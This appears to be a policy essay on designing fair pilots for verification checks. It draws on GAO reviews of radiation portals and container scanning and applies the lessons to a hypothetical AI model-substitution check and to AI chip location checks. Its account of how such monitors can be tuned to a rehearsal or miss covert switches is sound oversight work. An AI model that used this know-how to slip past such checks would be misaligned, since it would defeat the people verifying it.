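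After the second test, DNDO gave up on primary screening and proposed using the portals only for secondary inspection, at a cost of about $350 million, but they failed there as well. The Secretary told Congress in October 2011 that she had cancelled the programme, on which the department had spent more than $200 million, according to GAO.

The decision was probably right, although some of the evidence for it was weak. Before the last test, DNDO's analysis favoured running the portals in the mode designed for primary inspection. Afterwards, its officials concluded that the mode for secondary inspection would have worked better. A review board also judged the portals unsuitable because ports could not hold trucks to an average of two miles an hour, but DNDO could not show GAO any data to support this. An independent evaluator has to give a tool a fair chance, so the evaluator and the developer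 should agree on its settings before the test.

### The Secure Freight Initiative

A tool can also work at several pilot sites but be impossible to extend to more. In 2006 Congress ordered pilots at three foreign ports to test whether the United States could scan every container before it sailed. Scanning a container with a radiation monitor and an imaging machine usually took three to five minutes. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2009) reviews the resulting programme, the Secure Freight Initiative.

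Two months before scanning began in October 2007, Congress passed a law requiring all US-bound containers to be scanned by July 2012. The pilot could no longer inform the decision it was set up for, and CBP officials came to see it as the first phase of the full programme.

Some of the technology worked well. Officers in the United States could see a container's radiation readings, images and shipping data on one screen. But the share of containers scanned varied greatly from port to port.

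| Port | Containers sent to the US in fiscal year 2008 | Share scanned with imaging equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Qasim, Pakistan | 29,191 | 86% |
| Puerto Cortés, Honduras | 188,438 | 78% |
| Southampton, UK | 20,687 | 56% |
| Hong Kong | 894,080 | 3% |
| Busan, South Korea | 720,582 | 5% |

The simple average of the five rates is 46%. Weighted by each port's traffic, it is only about 13%.

The three smaller ports had few containers being transferred between ships. These are the hardest to scan because they are within reach only briefly, and CBP knew of no proven technology for scanning them. They made up about half of US-bound traffic in Hong Kong, 87% in Singapore and 99% at Salalah in Oman. Hong Kong also limited the trial to one of its nine terminals, and Busan to one of eight. Port officials worried about radiation from the imaging machines, so both ports made driving through the machines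 voluntary.

The programme also had more ordinary problems. Rain damaged equipment in Southampton, heat caused trouble at Qasim, and some trucks drove through too fast for the scanner to produce a usable image. Moving a container from a train to the scanner in Southampton cost about $60, and scanning of rail cargo there ended when the terminal operator stopped absorbing the cost. Singapore dropped out before scanning began. By June 2009 the United States had spent about $18.5 million on Salalah, where the programme still wasn't running.

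The programme had cost about $97 million in all. CBP roughly estimated that scanning worldwide would take 2,100 lanes at $9.7 million each, or about $20 billion. Congress had not specified who would pay, and foreign officials said their governments would not, because they thought the scanning mainly benefited the United States.

Expansion could also have damaged arrangements that already worked. At one port, the trial made the host government less willing to inspect high-risk containers under an existing agreement. Companies that had tightened their security in exchange for fewer inspections would have lost much of that benefit. A universal location check on AI chips could have a similar effect on operators who now admit inspectors voluntarily, unless the rules give them something in return.

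CBP never carried out the feasibility analysis that the 2006 law required. Instead, the department chose to focus on a limited number of high-risk ports and planned to give every port an extension beyond 2012. This may have been a sensible compromise, but officials didn't make clear whether the smaller programme would replace universal scanning or lead up to it. GAO later testified that the feasibility of universal scanning was still unproven.

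An AI assurance pilot should include the kind of site most likely to defeat the check. For a location check, that may be a site with chips that one cloud company rents to another, which then rents them out by the hour. A trial limited to operators that use their own chips wouldn't show whether the verifier could keep track of who was responsible for a rented one.

### Rules for a fair test

GAO's *DATA Act* (2016) sets out five leading practices for designing pilots, drawn from the office's earlier work and academic research. The table applies them to the pension pilot.

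| Practice | Application to the pension pilot |
|---|---|
| Set clear, measurable objectives | Find out how many staged switches the check detects, and at what cost |
| State the method and how to collect the data | Specify which records the supplier keeps, who collects them and when, and compare the check with surprise inspections |
| Choose criteria for judging whether the lessons apply elsewhere | List what other sites would change, such as older chips, heavier traffic or a different supplier |
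| Plan the analysis in detail | Decide who scores the switches, and how to count missing records |
| Communicate with those affected, in both directions, at every stage | Consult clerks, the supplier's engineers and pensioners' groups before April and again before the decision in July |

GAO used these practices to assess a federal pilot on simplifying the reports that grant recipients and contractors have to file. The grants half of the pilot followed some of the practices, but the contracts half had no specific method, data plan or criteria for wider use. GAO later found that the results of the two halves also differed considerably, and that the guidance issued at the end covered only grants. This is consistent with better planning having made the difference, though one case can't prove it.

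The British Treasury's Magenta Book adds two practices mentioned above, registering plans in advance and comparing results with what would have happened anyway. Australian Treasury guidance suggests judging a pilot on how well the team carried it out, early evidence of promise, feasibility, and scalability. The container trial did tolerably on execution and early promise at its smaller ports, but badly on scalability.

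The ministry can publish the pension plan in advance while keeping the dates and types of switch secret. If it has to alter the plan, it should add a dated note explaining why.

The pension plan also needs a clearer separation of roles. The laboratory operates the check, so it should not score its own results. The scoring could work like this:

1. The independent tester writes a list of the staged switches and gives a sealed copy to the ministry's internal auditors.
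2. Two of the supplier's engineers make the switches without telling the colleagues who hand over the records. Otherwise, those colleagues might prepare the records for those days with unusual care.
3. The laboratory sends a dated verdict for each day to the ministry and the tester.
4. The auditors open the list after the last verdict, and the tester counts the hits, misses and false alarms.

Neither the laboratory's fee nor the tester's should depend on the score.

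The laboratory will still need a rehearsal to set its threshold. To avoid repeating what happened in Nevada, the tester should keep half of the substitute models out of the rehearsal and report the results for each half separately. If the laboratory catches nine of ten switches to models used in the rehearsal but only five of ten to the others, it has probably tuned the check to the rehearsal.

The final report should cover every run, including those the team abandoned or repeated, and every repair. Suppliers may object that publishing a weakness helps cheaters. The public version can state that one kind of switch went undetected, while other buyers receive the details in confidence until somebody fixes the problem.

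An AI check also needs more frequent retesting than a portal monitor, because the supplier may replace the model several times a year. How much to repeat depends on what has changed:

- After a model update, the laboratory prepares a new reference copy, and the tester stages at least ten switches, including some back to the old version.
- After an update to firmware or serving software, the laboratory first checks honest runs for new false alarms, and the tester then stages a few switches.
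- After a change to the check itself, the tester repeats the full trial.

Ten switches are too few to measure a detection rate precisely, but they are usually enough to show that a check has stopped working. If each model retest costs £4,000, retesting after three updates a year will cost £12,000 and reduce the check's expected net gain from £80,000 a year to £68,000. Retesting after monthly updates would cost £48,000 a year and reduce the gain to £32,000, so the ministry may prefer a contract that groups updates together.

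### Choosing among four decisions

On 30 July, the head of pension operations will have the results and must decide what to do with the check. The plan lists three options, but the ministry could also keep the check for a narrower purpose.

| Decision | When it is appropriate | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | The check meets every pass mark, including at the hardest site | A yearly budget, contract terms, trained staff, red teaming before large orders, and a date for the next test |
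| Change and repeat | The team knows what went wrong and can afford to fix it | A new trial with new violations, an end date, and a limit on further attempts |
| Keep for a narrow use | The check works for one claim, site or adversary but not for others | Separate pass marks for that use, and a written statement of what the check does not cover |
| Stop | The check fails and has no affordable remedy, or adds too little | Continued use of existing checks, return or deletion of data and keys, and a prompt report on the lessons |

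Expansion should proceed in stages. One lesson from the portal programme was to start each phase only when the previous one has met its criteria, regardless of the schedule. The organisation also has to be ready. ACT-IAC's *Pilots to Production* (2026), a white paper on US government technology projects, attributes many failed pilots more to poor governance, security, commitment and change management than to technical faults. That explanation fits the container trial fairly well, but the portals had serious technical faults that better management could not have hidden for long.

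A team that changes the check has to retest both detection and false alarms. After the first field test, the developers reduced the portals' false alarms by requiring a stronger signal before the software raised an alarm. Such a change can also make a detector miss real threats. The laboratory would face the same risk if it tolerated a larger gap between its own tokens and the supplier's.

Keeping the tool for a narrow use is tempting because nobody has to admit that it failed. DNDO's acting director said the portals had met the criteria for secondary inspection by wide margins, but they later failed the field test for that use. Five of them were then sent to gather data at truck weigh stations, where trucks can be slowed to the necessary speed. In the pension service, the ministry might keep recomputation to detect switches to smaller models and rely on inspections to detect lower-precision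 copies. It should then expect to pay less, since recomputation would be doing only part of the job.

If the ministry stops the check, it still has to decide whether the AI model may sort applications. If it has no other reliable way to notice a switch, clerks should keep reading every application.

### Paying for the check and passing on the lessons

The conditional £40,000 would pay for the check only until March 2028. After that, the ministry needs a permanent budget of about £72,000 a year, including three retests. It should also decide who pays if the supplier's updates become more frequent. The container programme was hard to extend partly because it had not settled who would pay.

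If other public bodies want the same check, somebody has to turn the pilot's method into a standard. The standard should define the record format, the tolerance for mismatched tokens, the time allowed for a verdict and the treatment of missing data. A simple way to test a draft is to give it to a second laboratory with 100 of the pilot's records. If the second laboratory reaches different verdicts, the method still depends on knowledge that the first laboratory hasn't written down, and accrediting both laboratories wouldn't solve this.

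Britain has been poor at collecting this kind of knowledge. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending for Parliament, found in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that DSIT had no systematic way to gather and share what departments learned from AI pilots. In an earlier National Audit Office survey, 70% of responding public bodies were piloting or planning AI tools, but the committee saw little evidence of success at scale. It warned that isolated pilots could duplicate cost and effort. For example, twelve ministries could each spend £250,000 discovering that the same check fails after a firmware update.

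The Public Accounts Committee recommended a mechanism for sharing results and a plan for developing the most promising tools. It also welcomed new guidance on evaluating AI and a planned "AI Knowledge Hub". Progress on its other recommendations has been slow. *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of DSIT's May update to the committee, lists several delays, including an eight-month delay to work on AI procurement. The summary doesn't mention the recommendation on pilots, so the ministry should make its own arrangements for sharing results.

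American agencies have a similar problem. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that four of them, including the Department of Homeland Security, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases because their own policies didn't require it. All four agreed to change this. Homeland Security had received much the same advice after the portal programme. DNDO had not intended to review what went wrong until a senior official ordered it to. The review came out two years after the last field test and contained 32 lessons. The department couldn't produce a similar report for any other cancelled programme.

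Experts consulted by GAO said such reviews should be compulsory and done promptly, while the people involved are still available and remember the details. They also recommended sharing the reports widely, after editing them to limit damage to reputations. It is reasonable to remove an engineer's name, but harmful to remove the fault or the conditions that caused it. In the pension case, the ministry could send other public bodies a two-page note in August with the failed runs, actual costs and contract terms, without waiting for the laboratory's full report in September.

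### When protection is urgent

Smugglers and dishonest suppliers will remain active during a pilot. If a new check would catch even half of them, each month of testing lets through some violations that the check could have stopped. This is a serious objection to delaying wider use for testing, particularly where no protection exists.

It was much weaker for the radiation portals, because the old monitors were already screening nearly all the cargo and the new ones would mostly have replaced them. GAO argued that the effort to deploy the new portals distracted DNDO from closing gaps elsewhere in the country's defences against nuclear smuggling. Rushing the tests did not save time either. DNDO turned down stronger test materials in November 2006 to meet a deadline the following June, but the portals were still failing field tests four years later. Better tests in 2007 could have exposed some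 of the programme's problems sooner, though they might not have saved it.

An urgent threat is a better reason to add an untested check than to replace an existing check with it. Suppose inspectors catch 300 of every 1,000 diverted chips. If a location check that catches only 200 replaces the inspections, 100 more diverted chips will go unnoticed. If the location check runs alongside the inspections, together they should catch at least 300, as long as false alarms don't take up too much of the inspectors' time.

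A regulator could therefore require the location check immediately, on four conditions. Inspections would continue as before. Evaluators would begin staging violations in the first week. Operators would get no lighter treatment for passing the check until it had passed its own tests. The requirement would lapse after a year unless the regulator published the error rates and renewed it.

Some testing can also be quick. In about two weeks of testing at real ports, CBP found that the first version of the portals sent more trucks to secondary inspection than the equipment it was meant to improve on. A two-week trial at the busiest site, with a few staged violations, may be enough to stop officials from relying on a faulty check, though it can't prove that a check works.
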